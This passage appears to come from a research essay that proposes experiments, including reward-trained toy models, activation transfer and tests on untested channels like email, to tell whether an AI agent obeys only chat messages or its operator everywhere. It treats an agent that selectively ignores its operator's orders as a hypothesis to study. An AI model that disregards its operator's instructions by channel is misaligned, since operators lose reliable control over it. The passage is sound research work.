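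Researchers would do well to try the method first on small models trained to have a known structure. They could reward one model for obeying only chat messages and another for obeying its operator everywhere, then check that the experiment distinguishes the two. With models whose weights are public, they could also transfer the activity that a chat message produces into a run where the request is in the log, as in the maze experiments. If the agent then obeys more often, while the copy's answers about the request stay the same, the transfer has probably changed a motivation rather than a belief.

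The copy's answers might still be misleading, since a model can describe a request correctly when asked but fail to use that understanding when it acts. A defender of the single-goal description could also say that the agent prefers orders that arrive by chat. To test whether this preference explains the agent's behavior or only redescribes it, researchers would need to ask the defender to predict how the agent will respond to orders sent through an untested channel, such as email, and then run the experiment.
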